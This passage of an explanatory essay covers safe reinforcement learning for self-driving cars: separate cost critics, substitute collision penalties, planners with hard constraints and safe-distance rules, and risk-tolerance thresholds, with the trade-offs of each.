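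Constrained learning can use the same separation. A cost critic predicts how often crashes will happen, and training then multiplies that small number by the penalty λ. If the crash risk is 2%, the critic learns to predict 0.02 whether λ is 5 or 1,000. It still has to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.1% risk, which takes many examples of crashes.

The split also has limits. Cai and Hsu train the network on the sum of the two parts' errors, and both parts share its early layers, so large collision errors can still disturb the estimate of progress. They ran no test without the split. Their planner with learned estimates had near misses in 0.57% of time steps, compared with 1.0% for the planner alone, but it also drove more slowly, at 2.74 metres per second instead of 3.53. Either the learned guidance or the lower speed could explain the drop in near misses.

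The large penalty was learnable only with the planner's help. Training a policy directly from rewards required a different penalty because the original was too large and too rare. The substitute subtracts 1/(9t²) points per step, where t is the estimated time to a collision in seconds. It subtracts 0.03 points at two seconds and 0.11 at one second, while driving at full speed earns 0.05. The car therefore loses points before every crash, but the designer has given up the original penalty.

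### Safety rules outside the learned policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a learned system should set the car's goals, within limits set by a fixed planner on what the car may do. The learned system outputs "Desires", which consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car (give way, go first or keep clear). The planner uses these to rank possible paths. If the label is "give way", for example, a path receives no penalty for reaching the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. If it arrives before then, the penalty grows the earlier it arrives.

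The planner then picks the best path that satisfies hard constraints, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. On the ten-kilometre trip, it would reject a dangerous gap whether merging earned 0.5 points or 500. The learned part no longer needs an enormous accident penalty, which removes the main source of noise in its training.

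This protection depends on the predictions and on how far ahead the planner looks. In the 2016 demonstration, each path covered one second. A car can need three seconds or more to stop, so a path can be clear for one second and still make a crash inevitable. A safe-distance rule addresses this. Yan and colleagues define the safe distance as the gap a car needs to avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap must be about 36 metres if the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car can brake at 5 after a half-second delay.

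No rule can prevent every accident. A car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another driver from hitting it, and it could meet a rule requiring absolute safety only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) therefore propose a rule requiring the car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They want the rule to permit normal, assertive driving, and they leave some of its parameters for discussion with regulators. Society would then decide openly how much risk to accept, instead of leaving that decision implicit in a reward function's penalty.

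Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simpler version at a junction. The agent could wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. Software added a wide margin for error and removed any option whose predicted path overlapped another car's. They recorded no collisions while training each network on 20,000 simulated drives, but 20,000 drives without a collision are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about one collision in 6,700 drives. The method assumes that other drivers behave roughly as predicted, and Isele and colleagues acknowledge that it may also remove safe options and make the car slower than necessary.

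In junction tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the safety model. The filter with a simplified model had slightly more violations than the agent with no filter, and the backup policy left the car stuck on 42% of drives. RUDC-T uses a more detailed model that limits how quickly the car can use up its safety margin. In a similar rule from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a margin of 0.5 may shrink by at most 20% in one step, to 0.4. RUDC-T tightens its rule when its networks' outputs for an action differ and relaxes it when they are close. It still had violations on 4.5% of drives, so a constraint can be broken in traffic even if the planner treats it as absolute.

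### Safety first, progress second

A designer can also rank the objectives. The agent first finds the options with the lowest crash risk and considers progress only to choose among them. No amount of progress can then compensate for extra risk, as in Kolobov and colleagues' account of how Everest climbers should plan. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk for each in turn. They object that such methods need careful tuning and depend on predefined policies.

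Strict ranking also makes progress almost irrelevant. If driving carries a one-in-a-billion risk and parking carries none, the car parks. Two ways of driving almost never have exactly equal estimated risks, so the car would add an hour to its trip for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

The usual remedy is to set a risk tolerance. The designer might treat all manoeuvres with a crash risk below 0.01% as equally safe and let the car choose the fastest. Unlike a break-even risk, this threshold stays the same when the reward for merging doubles or the destination gets closer. But small risks still add up, so the designer also needs a limit for the whole drive. Ten manoeuvres with a 0.01% risk each give a crash risk of about 0.1% per trip. The car must also distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, which it can learn to do only from a very large number of drives or from a reliable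 model of how other drivers behave.
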